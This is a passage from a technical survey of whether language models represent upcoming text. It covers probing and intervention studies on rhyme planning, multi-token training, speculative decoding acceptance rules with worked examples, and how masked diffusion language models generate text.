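| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the line break. Around its thirtieth layer, control over the rhyme passed from the rhyme word to the line break, and Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, the components that move information between positions. The other models, including a Llama more than twice as large, relied on the rhyme word throughout, even though probes could also read the rhyme from the line break in the largest of them. A strong probe result therefore doesn't reliably show that a model uses the information.

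The experiment used only five pairs of prompts. Ma and Rui also leave open whether Gemma-3-27B normally uses the line-break state or responds to it only when someone inserts a different one. And the state seems to fix a sound rather than a word. After the replacement with "fear", the model might write "appear" or any other word with the right ending. A comparison with Anscombe may still hold, because her agents often know their actions only under broad descriptions, as when a poet knows that she is writing a line to rhyme with "fear" before she knows how it will end.

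Hanna and Ameisen use a stricter definition. They count a model as planning only if it represents a later word or concept in advance, and that representation both causes the model to write the word or concept and shapes the preceding words to fit it. They call the first condition forward planning and the second backward planning. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin", and already represents Austin at the word "Texas". If deleting that representation prevents the model from writing "Austin", the model was planning forward. It was also planning backward only if the representation helped produce "is", which is unlikely because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

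The condition comes from a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues (2025). Given a line about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found a representation of "rabbit" before Haiku began writing that line. When they altered the representation, both the final word and the words leading up to it changed.

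Hanna and Ameisen studied open models, starting with a much shorter distance, one word ahead. A model reads "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to choose between "a" and "an". The right choice depends on the next word, "accountant". They tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it. To see why, they used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's computation into features that each ideally respond to one concept. Features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", and switching them off lowered the probability of "an". When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely, while boosting randomly chosen features did not.

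This is information about a later word that helps to produce an earlier one, which a next-token model lacks according to the transcript argument. But the planned word is only two tokens away, and the same models did much worse over the length of a couplet. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a new one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases, or up to 60 percent if a matching vowel was enough. The middle of the second line usually changed as well, but this did not help the models reach the new rhyme. A model steered toward that rhyme was no more likely to produce it when given the new middle than when given the original one.

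Hanna and Ameisen found some features in the larger models that seem to prepare a short phrase, such as one for "night" that is active before "in the night", but planning several tokens ahead was rare even at 14 billion parameters. Their results and Ma and Rui's both improve with model size in at least some respects, so larger models may well plan further.

They suspect that teacher forcing is partly to blame. During training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" before predicting the next word. It gets no such correction when generating its own text. With parallel heads, the second head at "is" has to predict "accountant" without seeing "an", but DeepSeek's sequential module still receives "an" first.

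### Comparing the two kinds of training

The most direct comparison of hidden states comes from work on faster generation. In *SEED*, Lin, Pynadath and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a 28-layer model. One copy received ordinary next-token training. The other also had a loss that trains its last two layers to predict several tokens in a row without running the first 26 layers again. For these predictions, the last two layers receive the input vectors of the most recent tokens and the key-value cache from the text before them. The input vectors only identify the tokens, so the predictions improve if the cache already contains information about the coming text. Training therefore pushes such information into the cache.

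That would fill a gap in the reply to the transcript argument, since an ordinary model's cache may contain nothing about the rest of the sentence. To see whether it worked, Lin and colleagues collected hidden states from the twenty-sixth layer of both copies at 20,000 positions in solutions to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They trained probes to predict the tokens one to five places ahead. In two runs, the probes predicted the more distant tokens better from the copy with the extra loss. Lin and colleagues ran the same comparison on programming and science questions. Both copies had the same size and fine-tuning data, so the extra loss is the likely cause. For these probes, they had the last layers predict shorter stretches of four tokens, so the result concerns a very short horizon.

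Lin and colleagues' probes had to predict the words of the dataset's solutions, whereas Ma and Rui's probes had to predict the models' own continuations. Lin and colleagues' result therefore shows that the hidden states contain more information about how such solutions usually continue, which may differ from how the model would continue them.

Lin and colleagues attribute better test scores to planning ahead. With the extra loss, the GSM8K score rose from 56.3 to 57.1 percent, and the scores on the programming and science questions each rose by 2.3 points. But the GSM8K score depended on the weight of the extra loss. At half the weight of the ordinary loss, the score was 59.1 percent. At double the weight it was 55.1 percent, lower than with ordinary training. If more information about later tokens improves the answers, giving too much weight to learning it seems to cancel that benefit.

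Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, object to probes on the ground that a probe may do some of the work itself. They instead trained networks to compress large groups of hidden states into codes, and measured how much the code for the prompt reveals about the code for a later position. The measure is mutual information:

*I*(*A*;*B*) = Σ *p*(*a*,*b*) log [*p*(*a*,*b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))]

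Here *A* is the code that summarizes the network's computation over the prompt, and *B* is the code for the final hidden state from which the model predicts a particular later token. Suppose each can take two equally common values. If the values always match, the mutual information is 1 bit. If they match three times out of four, it is about 0.19 bits, and if they match half the time, as expected by chance, it is zero. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divided each result by the largest one in the same experiment, so their curves show how quickly the information declines with distance but not how many bits there are.

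The researchers trained models the size of GPT-3 Small (about 125 million parameters) with either next-token loss or parallel heads like those of Gloeckle and colleagues. The first task was to continue sentences in an artificial grammar. In the next-token model, the prompt's information about later positions fell to about a fifth of its initial value by ten tokens ahead. In the multi-token model, it fell slightly more slowly over the same distance. They conclude that multi-token training did not substantially extend how far ahead the models represent upcoming tokens.

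Their second task was to find a path through a network of numbered points from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Each problem had two correct paths and one decoy that shared no points between the start and the goal. Short paths had two points to fill in and long paths had four. With both kinds of training, the prompt revealed more about the second missing point than about the first on short paths, as if the model were working backward from the goal. The information therefore did not steadily decline in this task.

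The researchers also compared how much the prompt revealed about the correct path the model did not take with how much it revealed about the decoy. A ratio above 1 means the prompt revealed more about the unused correct path.

| Task and measure | Next-token training | Multi-token training |
|---|---|---|
| Short paths, share solved | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Long paths, share solved | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Short paths, ratio | 7.60 | 6.29 |
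| Long paths, ratio | 1.45 | 1.82 |

Multi-token training made a large difference to the share of long paths that the model solved, but its ratio on those paths varied considerably between runs, and the next-token model had the higher ratio on short paths. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues find no consistent difference between the two kinds of training. The information about unused paths also shows why looking ahead differs from having decided. A model whose hidden states represent two good routes has made some progress toward choosing one, but may not yet have chosen.

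Together, these experiments suggest that next-token models already carry information about later steps when a task requires it, and that multi-token training adds somewhat more, mostly within the next few tokens. The striking result on long paths may come less from looking further ahead than from getting the first step right. The first missing point is the hardest to predict, and Gloeckle and colleagues argue that multi-token losses give extra weight to steps on which later ones depend.

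### What else the model might learn

Multi-token training could also improve planning by teaching a model more about the world it has to plan in. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, make this case mathematically for a very simple network that finds paths. It has one layer, and the researchers fix its attention on the destination. It chooses the next point *k* by adding two numbers:

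score(*k*) = *M*(current point, *k*) + *V*(destination, *k*)

*M* is high if the training paths contained a direct link from the current point to *k*. *V* is high if they contained a path to the destination that passed through *k*.

For example, a model might be trained on three routes on a one-way railway, from Paris through Lyon and Turin to Rome, from Geneva through Turin to Milan, and from Bern to Geneva. To get from Bern to Rome, it should go to Geneva first, but no training route to Rome passed through Geneva, so *V*(Rome, Geneva) is low. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier work in which next-token models solved over 90 percent of problems when the start was at most one link away from a training route to the destination, but only about 60 percent when it was two links away, as Bern is here.

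Two-token prediction adds a matrix that converts scores for the next point into scores for the point after it, and gradually learns which points follow which. When the model is at Paris on the way to Rome, it also has to predict Turin, two steps ahead. If its probability for Turin is too low, training raises the scores of all the points that it has learned lead to Turin. These include Geneva as well as Lyon, so *V*(Rome, Geneva) rises too. The model has learned that Geneva is on the way to Rome, although no route in its training data shows this. The same correction raises *M*(Paris, Geneva), although there is no link from Paris to Geneva. Zhong and colleagues report that in their experiments this side effect was limited and the benefit outweighed it.

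The trained model then writes one token at a time, choosing from these improved scores. It has learned more about which steps lead where, much as a traveller who learns that Geneva leads to Rome can plan a journey better without yet knowing which way she will go. So a multi-token model can solve more planning problems without looking any further ahead while it writes.

Gloeckle and colleagues' small experiments are consistent with this. They trained models of 1 million to 1 billion parameters on children's stories and tested them on stories in which they had replaced the characters' names with random two-token names. Once a name has appeared, a model that sees its first token again should be able to supply the second by copying. This skill, called induction, consists of looking back at the earlier text to continue a repeated pattern. Two-token training made models of up to 30 million parameters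 much better at it, but the advantage was gone by 100 million. Gloeckle and colleagues suggest that multi-token training helps a network learn to move information between positions, and that larger networks learn this anyway.

Multi-token training had a more lasting advantage on their polynomial arithmetic task, in which models evaluated expressions combining several polynomials and wrote down the coefficients of the result. It helped at every level of difficulty, including on expressions with more operations than any in the training data, and it helped more than increasing model size from 30 to 100 million parameters. A model may need to compute intermediate results before it can write the first coefficient, which makes the task well suited to studying preparation. But Gloeckle and colleagues scored only the answers, so their results don't show whether the better models had worked out more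 of the result in advance or had just learned better arithmetic.

None of these comparisons establishes that multi-token training gives a model more information about its upcoming words that it then uses to write them. Lin and colleagues read information out of hidden states, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured how closely earlier and later states are related. Ma and Rui's replacement experiment would be a better test. One could train two otherwise identical models, one on next-token prediction and one on multi-token prediction, give each the line about fright, and swap in the hidden state from "fear" at the line break. If the swap changed the second line's rhyme more often in the multi-token model, the training would have strengthened a state that helps produce the text. If only the probes improved, the model might still be finding its rhyme by looking back at the last word of the previous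 line, as Llama-3.1-70B does.

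## Do draft tokens shape the text that follows?

Developers can remove a model's extra heads before using it to generate text, or keep them to speed up generation. If kept, the extra heads propose the next few tokens, called draft tokens, and the main model (the trunk with its first head) checks them. This is a form of speculative decoding. Because the program uses these predictions while producing the text they predict, they are an obvious place to look for knowledge of upcoming text that helps cause that text. Whether draft tokens influence the text depends on the rule for accepting them.

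### Checking several drafts at once

A model normally needs four passes through the network to write four tokens, because each pass needs the token before it. But if something else supplies four tokens, the model can compute its predictions at all four positions in a single pass, as it does in training. For a large model, this takes about as long as an ordinary pass. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) explain in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* that most of the time goes into moving weights and cached results through memory, and a few extra tokens add little to that.

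Stern, Shazeer and Uszkoreit (2018), in *Blockwise Parallel Decoding for Deep Autoregressive Models*, introduced an early version for models that always pick the most probable token. In their example, the heads propose "in", "the" and "bus" as the next three words. The main model then computes its own first choice at each position, given the drafts before it. Its first two choices match the drafts, but after "in the" its first choice is "car". The program keeps "in the", drops "bus", and takes its next drafts from the position of "the". The checking pass has already computed those drafts, so each round needs only one pass.

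Under this rule, a drafted word is kept only if the main model would have written the same word. The finished text is therefore identical to what the model would have written without drafts.

### The rule for random sampling

A model that picks its words at random needs a different rule, because it has no single correct next word to compare with the draft. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and Chen and colleagues arrived at the same rule independently. Let *q*(*x*) be the probability with which the drafting step chose the token *x*, and *p*(*x*) the probability that the main model gives it. The program keeps the draft with probability

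min(1, *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*))

If it rejects the draft, it draws a replacement from a new set of probabilities:

*p*′(*x*) = max(0, *p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)) / Σᵧ max(0, *p*(*y*) − *q*(*y*))

The replacement is always a token to which the drafting step gave a lower probability than the main model did. The program also drops every draft token after the rejected one, because the main model scored them as continuations of text that included the rejected token. If every draft token is accepted, the program draws one more token from the main model's probabilities. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) calls this a bonus token.

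Suppose a story has reached "The baby was a", and the only possible next words are "boy" and "girl". The main model gives each a probability of 0.5, but the head gives "boy" 0.8 and "girl" 0.2. The program keeps a draft of "boy" with probability 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and always keeps a draft of "girl". After a rejection, the difference *p* − *q* is negative for "boy" and positive for "girl", so the replacement is always "girl". On average, 100 runs come out like this:

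| Draft | Runs | Kept | Replaced by "girl" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "boy" | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| "girl" | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The story ends up with a boy in 50 runs and a girl in 50, just as it would without drafts.

Leviathan and colleagues prove that this procedure never changes a token's probability. The probability that a token *x* is drafted and kept is *q*(*x*) × min(1, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)), which equals the smaller of *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*). The probability that it is added as a replacement is *p*(*x*) minus that smaller number. The two add up to *p*(*x*), whatever *q* is. Even a drafting step that picked tokens at random would leave the probabilities unchanged, though it would save very little time.

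Chen and colleagues checked this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using a separate 4-billion-parameter model to write the drafts. The drafts made Chinchilla about twice as fast at writing news summaries and about 2.5 times as fast at writing Python programs. It solved 47.0 percent of the HumanEval problems with drafts and 45.1 percent without, which the researchers treat as equal. They don't expect identical texts, even without random sampling, because the two methods round numbers slightly differently and one changed token can alter everything after it.

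### What a draft can change

Exact checking thus leaves the probability of every possible text unchanged, apart from rounding. A head that strongly favours boys doesn't make the model write about boys more often. Better predictions from the head only make the writing faster.

A draft can still be part of the cause of a particular word, in the everyday sense of "cause". In the example, a draft of "girl" is always accepted, while a draft of "boy" is replaced by "girl" in three cases out of eight. If the drafting step had drawn the other word, the story might have been about a different child. But the draft affects the text in the same way as the random number that selects a word in ordinary sampling. Half of the babies are still boys whether the head gives "boy" a probability of 0.8 or 0.3.

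A draft also cannot affect the words before it, because the program checks drafts from left to right and accepts or rejects each one based only on the text so far. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the representation of "rabbit" shaped the words leading up to the rhyme, which Hanna and Ameisen call backward planning. But if a fourth head drafts "rabbit", the program does not adjust the three words before it to lead there, and it discards the draft if the main model would not have written "rabbit" after those words.

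The first head uses the same trunk hidden state as the draft heads, so information about "rabbit" in that state might affect both the draft and the next word. The draft would then be like a barometer reading, which helps predict a storm but doesn't cause it, because both result from a fall in air pressure. Removing the draft heads doesn't change how the model tends to write, even if the hidden state they use contains something like a plan.

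### Looser rules

Some programs keep drafts that exact checking would reject. Stern and colleagues tried keeping any draft that was among the main model's two most probable words. Under this rule, the program would keep "bus" if the main model ranked it second to "car". The head's prediction would then have changed the text, and the main model would have to continue a sentence about a bus.

The table shows their results for English–German translation with blocks of ten tokens. BLEU is a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation.

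| Rule for keeping a draft | Tokens per pass | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Main model's first choice | 4.95 | 25.60 |
| Among its first two choices | 5.67 | 25.04 |
| Among its first three choices | 5.91 | 24.68 |

The looser rules were faster but made the translations slightly worse. Requiring the program to accept at least two or three tokens in every round lowered quality much more and gained little speed. If the program has to accept every block whole, the main model no longer checks anything and the heads write the text.

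*Efficient Adaptive Rejection Sampling for Accelerating Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models* (2025) loosens the rule for random sampling. The exact rule keeps a draft if *p*/*q* is at least as large as a random number between 0 and 1. The new rule first subtracts a tolerance from the random number. With a tolerance of 0.1, it would keep a draft of "boy" 72.5 percent of the time. If the rule for replacements stayed the same, 58 percent of the babies would be boys, so the head's bias toward "boy" would partly carry over into the text.

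The tolerance depends on how uncertain the main model is, because it is meant to save reasonable drafts that the exact rule rejects when many words are plausible. The head would therefore have the most influence where the main model is least certain. This comes closer to Anscombe's idea of knowledge that causes what it understands, because predicting a boy makes a boy more likely. However, developers accept this influence for the sake of speed, and a good drafting head would make it as small as possible, because if *q* matched *p* exactly, the program would keep every draft under either rule.

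### Effects of training the heads

Multi-token training can change what a model writes, but it does so by changing *p*, the main model's own probabilities. Gloeckle and colleagues found better programming scores when they tested multi-token-trained models without the extra heads, so drafts did not contribute to the improvement.

Stern and colleagues' experiments separate the two effects. They added heads to a translation model to predict blocks of eight tokens. When they trained only the heads and froze the rest of the network, the program kept an average of 1.76 tokens per pass, and the BLEU score stayed close to the original 26.00. Training the whole network made the model's output easier to predict, raising the average to 3.01 tokens, but the score fell to 24.27. Removing the heads afterwards would not have restored the original score.

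They got the best combination when they also replaced the human translations in the training data with a similar model's. The program then kept 4.69 tokens per pass with a score of 26.11. Machine translations are more uniform than human ones, so a model trained on them probably writes more predictable text. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a change in the text being predicted.

### What happens to rejected drafts

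In standard speculative decoding, the main model keeps no memory of rejected draft tokens, whereas a human writer who rejects a word may avoid it in the next sentence or find another place for it. When the program rejects a draft token, it discards that token and everything computed for the tokens after it. To keep the output exact, it also has to remove the keys and values that the checking pass computed at the rejected token. Otherwise, later positions could take in information about a word that is not in the text. Lin and colleagues' method saves time by reusing results from the checking pass when it writes new drafts, but it reuses only the results for text that passed the check.

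A rejected draft affects the word that replaces it. "Girl" always replaces a rejected "boy", because "girl" is the only word to which the head gave too low a probability. But this effect exactly cancels the head's bias, so each word is as likely to appear as it would be without the draft.

A developer could also give the drafting heads a record of their rejected tokens. Leviathan and colleagues' proof allows drafts from any source, so it would still apply as long as the main model did not receive the record. The system would then keep information about what it had nearly written. This might improve its drafts, but it would not change what the system tends to write.

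### How well models predict their own text

The share of draft tokens that are accepted directly measures how well a model's heads predict what the model will write, whereas training scores measure how well they predict other people's text. Gloeckle and colleagues tested seven-billion-parameter models trained to predict four tokens, with randomness turned off. The table shows the average number of tokens added per pass, including one from the main model.

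| Text | One draft | Two drafts | Three drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.88 | 2.57 | 3.12 |
| Books | 1.87 | 2.56 | 3.09 |
| Code | 1.94 | 2.78 | 3.50 |

On code, 2.5 out of 3 drafts survived on average, and the model wrote about three times as fast. On Wikipedia text, 2.1 out of 3 survived. Leviathan and colleagues give a formula for the average number of tokens per pass when every draft has the same chance α of surviving, provided that the ones before it did. With γ drafts, it is:

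(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

On Wikipedia text, a single draft token is accepted 88 percent of the time. If that rate held for all three drafts, the formula would give 3.34 tokens per pass. The measured figure is 3.12, so the heads are less reliable at predicting tokens further ahead.

A model that reads bytes and was trained to predict 32 at once added an average of 15.35 bytes of code per pass, or about six ordinary tokens. Ma and Rui's probes stopped detecting information about upcoming words in next-token models at a similar distance, though Ma and Rui used mixed text.

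DeepSeek-V3 has an extra module that receives the first token before it predicts the second. The model keeps this second token 85 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the topic. DeepSeek reports that this makes text generation 1.8 times as fast.

The 2026 placeholder method of Goel and colleagues makes many guesses for each token, so its success rate can't be compared directly with that of a single draft. In a Llama model with three billion parameters, the researchers also compared the hidden state at the placeholder with the one the model computes once it has the missing word. The two states were only partly alike, but they were more similar when the guess succeeded (about 0.45 on average) than when it failed (about 0.35), on a scale where identical directions score 1.

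Lin and colleagues measure speed, which also depends on how long the drafts take to compute. On school-level word problems, a small Qwen3 model generated 37.9 tokens per second on its own and 59.1 with a multi-token method from Apple. Their own method, which drafts with the model's last layers, was up to 2.7 times as fast as ordinary generation, averaged over several tasks. It stops drafting when the drafting layers give their next token too low a probability. Lin and colleagues say this probability reliably reflects the chance that a draft will be accepted. If so, the drafting layers both predict the upcoming text and estimate how reliable that prediction is.

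Predictable text inflates these rates. Chen and colleagues suggest that code does well partly because programmers reuse stock phrases such as "for i in range(len(arr)):", and partly because software often splits code into shorter tokens. After "for i in", almost any drafting method can supply "range". Leviathan and colleagues tested a table that proposes each token from the one before it. In English–German translation, about 20 percent of its drafts were accepted, although the table has no information about the source sentence. The average also counts every token equally, so a head could predict nine tokens in ten correctly and still miss every word that changes the direction of a story.

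How often drafts survive also depends on the sampling method. In Leviathan and colleagues' translation experiments, a small model's drafts survived 75 percent of the time when the main model always picked its most probable word, and 62 percent when it sampled at random. Under random sampling, a high survival rate may not mean that the head predicted the word. If the head and the main model both gave "boy" and "girl" a probability of 0.5, every draft would survive, although neither could predict which word would be sampled. Gloeckle and colleagues' figures are better evidence of prediction in this respect, because without random sampling a surviving draft has to match the one word that the model would have written.

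A high rate does not require access to the main model's hidden states either. The small translation model in those experiments was a separate network with 77 million parameters, less than 1% of the main model's size. It could only read the same text as the main model and predict what would come next. To find out whether a model's own heads have an advantage, researchers could compare them with an equally capable outside model on the same text, counting only the places where several continuations are plausible.

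## How does a diffusion language model write?

Extra heads predict a few tokens past the end of a text, whereas a diffusion language model predicts every missing token in a passage at once, including those that come before tokens already in place. Writing in parallel began in machine translation. In 2017, Jiatao Gu and colleagues built a neural network that produced all the words of a translated sentence at the same time. It was fast, but it chose each word independently of the others, so its translations often repeated words or left them out.

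Later systems improved the sentence over several passes. Mask-Predict, a 2019 method by Marjan Ghazvininejad and colleagues, starts with a row of blanks and fills them all in. It then blanks out the words with the lowest probabilities, predicts them again using the rest of the sentence, and repeats this a fixed number of times. Many diffusion language models now write in a similar way, but developers train them on general text.

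### Training on blanks

Image diffusion models learn to remove noise added to pictures. In masked diffusion, the noise is blanks in a text. For each training text, the software picks a random masking rate *t* between 0 and 1, then blanks out each token with probability *t*. The network must predict the original token at every blank. It can use tokens on both sides, so a later word like "window" can help it predict an earlier one like "opened".

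Hersche, Moor-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Masked Diffusion Language Models*, give the usual loss, which can be written as:

*L* = −E[(1/*t*) Σᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x̃*)]

Here *x̃* is the text with its blanks, *x*ᵢ is the original token at blank *i*, and the sum covers only the blanks. E is the average over training texts, masking rates and choices of blanks.

Suppose the text is "She opened the window and waited", *t* is 0.5, and the software hides "opened", "window" and "waited". If the network gives these words probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the penalties are about 0.9, 1.2 and 2.3. They total 4.4, which the factor 1/*t* doubles to 8.8. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, explain that the factor compensates for the varying number of blanks. A six-token text has an average of three blanks when *t* is 1/2, each counted twice, and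 an average of one when *t* is 1/6, counted six times.

This weighting also connects diffusion with next-token training. *Esoteric Language Models* (Sahoo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the weighted loss equals the loss of a model that writes one token at a time, averaged over every possible order. Six tokens, for example, can be written in 720 orders, and next-token training uses only one of them.

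### Six tokens in three steps

To generate text, the program puts a row of blanks after the user's prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for a sentence about a woman in a stuffy room, and the program allows six tokens and three steps. At each step, the network computes probabilities for every blank, and the program picks a candidate for each one. It keeps the two candidates with the highest probabilities and turns the others back into blanks, which engineers call remasking. With invented probabilities, the three steps might go like this:

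| Step | Visible | Predicted | Kept | Remasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ □ □ □ | She (0.7), opened (0.3), the (0.5), door (0.3), and (0.4), left (0.2) | She, the | opened, door, and, left |
| 2 | She □ the □ □ □ | opened (0.6), window (0.4), and (0.5), left (0.3) | opened, and | window, left |
| 3 | She opened the □ and □ | window (0.6), waited (0.4) | window, waited | none |

The network's candidate for the fourth word changed from "door" to "window" once "She" and "the" were filled in. Its candidate for the last word was "left" at two steps, but the finished sentence ends with "waited". A remasked candidate has no effect on the next step, because the network receives only a blank in its place.

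In the basic version, which Sahoo and colleagues describe, the program randomly chooses which positions to fill. With three equal steps, each blank has a one in three chance of being filled at the first step, each remaining blank has a one in two chance at the second, and the last step fills the rest. This also averages two tokens per step.

### How far the order departs from left to right

Training on random blanks does not fix the order in which a model writes, so the order depends on the program's rule for choosing positions. If the program filled only the leftmost blank at each step, the model would write in the same order as a next-token model. LLaDA, an open diffusion model with eight billion parameters, instead keeps the candidates with the highest probabilities. Dream-7B, another open model, fills the positions where its probabilities are least spread out.

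No rule seems to be best throughout a text. In *Unmask the State*, Kong, Choi and Jo (2026) tested three diffusion models on ten tasks to see when changing the rule for a single step would help. On some tasks, most of the possible benefit came from a small share of steps. When LLaDA filled in structured data, changing the rule at the most promising 10 percent of steps captured 57 percent of the possible benefit. On many other tasks, their method could hardly identify the promising steps.

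A program can also restrict where the model writes. Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Block Diffusion*, divide the text into blocks of equal length. The model completes the blocks from left to right and uses diffusion to fill in each one. The log probability of the whole text is then a sum over blocks:

log *p*(*x*) = Σ_b log *p*(block *b* | blocks 1…*b*−1)

With blocks of three tokens, the model would finish "She opened the" before starting on "window and waited". If each block were one token long, it would be a next-token model. Arriola and colleagues checked this by measuring perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text (lower is better). A next-token model scored 22.88 and a diffusion model with one-token blocks scored 25.56. They traced the gap to the random masking, which hides only half of the tokens on average, giving the model half as many predictions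 to learn from. When they hid the token in every block, the diffusion model also scored 22.88.

Block diffusion also has a practical advantage. A standard diffusion model needs the number of blanks set in advance, whereas a block model can keep adding blocks until the text is complete.

Another design choice is whether the program can take back a token it has kept. In standard masked diffusion, it can't. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* treats this as a defining property of the method, and *DSL-LLaDA* (2026) points out that the model therefore cannot correct a bad choice. If the program had kept "door" at the first step, the rest of the sentence about the woman would have had to fit that word.

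Some programs do allow revision. ReMDM, for example, sometimes turns kept tokens back into blanks so that the network predicts them again. Hersche and colleagues tried it on a diffusion model with 169 million parameters, which wrote texts of 1,024 tokens in 1,024 steps. They scored the texts with MAUVE, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing. The standard procedure scored 0.034 and ReMDM scored 0.411. Revision evidently helps a great deal, at least in a small model. But the model has to reread its text to detect what no longer fits, so revision makes it more dependent on the text it has already written.

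During training, another kind of diffusion replaces tokens with random tokens instead of blanks. Any token may then be wrong, so the model can change any of them at any step. Ni and colleagues found that masked diffusion consistently worked better in large models.

### Comparisons with next-token models

LLaDA and Dream-7B are still common test models in research published in 2026. Commercial diffusion models include Google DeepMind's Gemini Diffusion and Inception's Mercury, both introduced in 2025. Ni and colleagues describe LLaDA as competitive with the best open next-token models of its time, and the commercial models as unusually fast for their ability in code and mathematics. The models also differ in training data and computing budgets, so it is hard to tell how much the method of writing matters.

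Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, removed most of these differences by training one small model of each kind on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories. Both models trained for 20,000 steps on the same type of hardware, which took 108 minutes for the next-token model and 113 minutes for the diffusion model. The next-token model's predictions of unseen stories were best after 14,000 steps and then got worse, a sign that it had begun to memorize its training data. The diffusion model was still improving when training ended.

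When each model wrote 1,000 stories, 99.8 percent of the next-token model's stories began with "Once". The diffusion model's openings varied far more, but its grammar was less reliable. One of its stories opens with dialogue before continuing with "Once upon a time". Vicentino attributes the variety to the order of writing, since the diffusion model can write the middle of a story before the beginning. However, the diffusion model also started at a temperature of 1.2 and had a penalty for repeating words, while the next-token model wrote at a temperature of 0.8. Either the higher temperature or the penalty could have produced more varied openings. The diffusion model also had about a third more parameters, and Vicentino trained each model only once.

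In Hersche and colleagues' comparison, a next-token model with the same basic network scored 0.76 on MAUVE, much better than their standard diffusion model's 0.034. Diffusion models also seem to need more text. From many training runs, Ni and colleagues estimate that, for a given computing budget, a diffusion model does best with two to five times as much training data as a next-token model. They took the next-token figures from a 2022 study of other models, so this comparison is less well controlled than Vicentino's. However, diffusion models benefit from many more passes over the same data than next-token models do, perhaps because the blanks are in different places each time.

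### What survives from one step to the next

A diffusion model's hidden states seem a promising place to look for advance knowledge. At the first step in the table, the network computed a hidden state for each of the six positions before the program had chosen any words, and all six could draw on one another. In *Looped Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) had a diffusion model run its second and third layers up to 12 times in a row within a single step. With more repetitions, the blanks drew more on other blanks, and the model solved Sudoku puzzles that an ordinary model of the same depth could not. The method also raised the score on school-level word problems by 8.5 points.

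But in the standard procedure these states last only one step. The program passes the kept tokens to the next step and discards everything else. *MetaState* (2026) calls this the "Information Island" problem. At the third step, the network receives "She opened the □ and □", with nothing to indicate that it had already given "window" the highest probability for the first blank.

A next-token model keeps more than this in its key-value cache. A standard diffusion model can't reuse stored results exactly, because the hidden states at each position depend on the whole text. When "opened" appears in the second position, the correct hidden states for every other position change too, including those for the prompt, so the network has to process the whole text again.

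The transcript argument claims that a model can register what it is writing only by processing the words already written. That is false of a next-token model, because of its cache, but true of a standard diffusion model as it moves from one step to the next. If a researcher altered the diffusion model's hidden states at the first step, the change could reach the second step only by affecting which tokens the program kept. In this respect, a diffusion model, which predicts a whole passage in advance, is closer to Anscombe's detective than a model that predicts a single token.

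In theory, the model loses nothing by starting afresh at each step. Ni and colleagues note that the correct probabilities for a blank depend only on the visible tokens, so a perfect network could work them out from those tokens. The recomputed states also tend to be very similar from one step to the next. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared LLaDA's final hidden states at consecutive steps while it solved ten word problems. The average similarity was between 0.96 and 0.99, where 1 means the states point in the same direction. The program was adding only two tokens to a 128-token answer at each step, so most of the text was unchanged.

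Some newer designs do store results. Sahoo and colleagues let each token draw only on tokens written before it, wherever they are in the text. A token's stored results then stay valid, and on long texts their model is 14 to 65 times as fast as a standard diffusion model. Other programs reuse out-of-date results for a while, especially for the prompt, which never changes. This introduces a small error.

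Block diffusion also uses a cache, but fills it after each block is written. In Arriola and colleagues' procedure, once a block is complete, the program runs the network over the finished tokens and stores the keys and values from that run. By then it has discarded the hidden states that gave "window" its probability. The stored keys and values help produce the next block, but they played no part in producing the block they were computed from. A next-token model's cache, by contrast, comes from the computation that produced its words.

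### Carrying discarded predictions forward

Several research groups have tried to keep what the standard procedure throws away. Hersche and colleagues' method, soft masking, changes the input vector for each remaining blank. Instead of an ordinary blank, the network receives a mixture of the blank and its own best candidates from the step before:

input = (1 − λ)**m** + λ Σᵢ πᵢ**v**ᵢ

**m** is the vector for a blank and **v**ᵢ is the vector for candidate *i*. The weights πᵢ are the candidates' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. λ sets the share of the mixture that comes from the candidates, and is larger when the network was more certain.

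Suppose the network's first step gives "door" a probability of 0.3 in the fourth position, "window" 0.2 and "letter" 0.1. If the method uses three candidates and λ is 0.6, the second step receives a vector for that position that is 40 percent blank, 30 percent "door", 20 percent "window" and 10 percent "letter". The network may still choose any word for the position.

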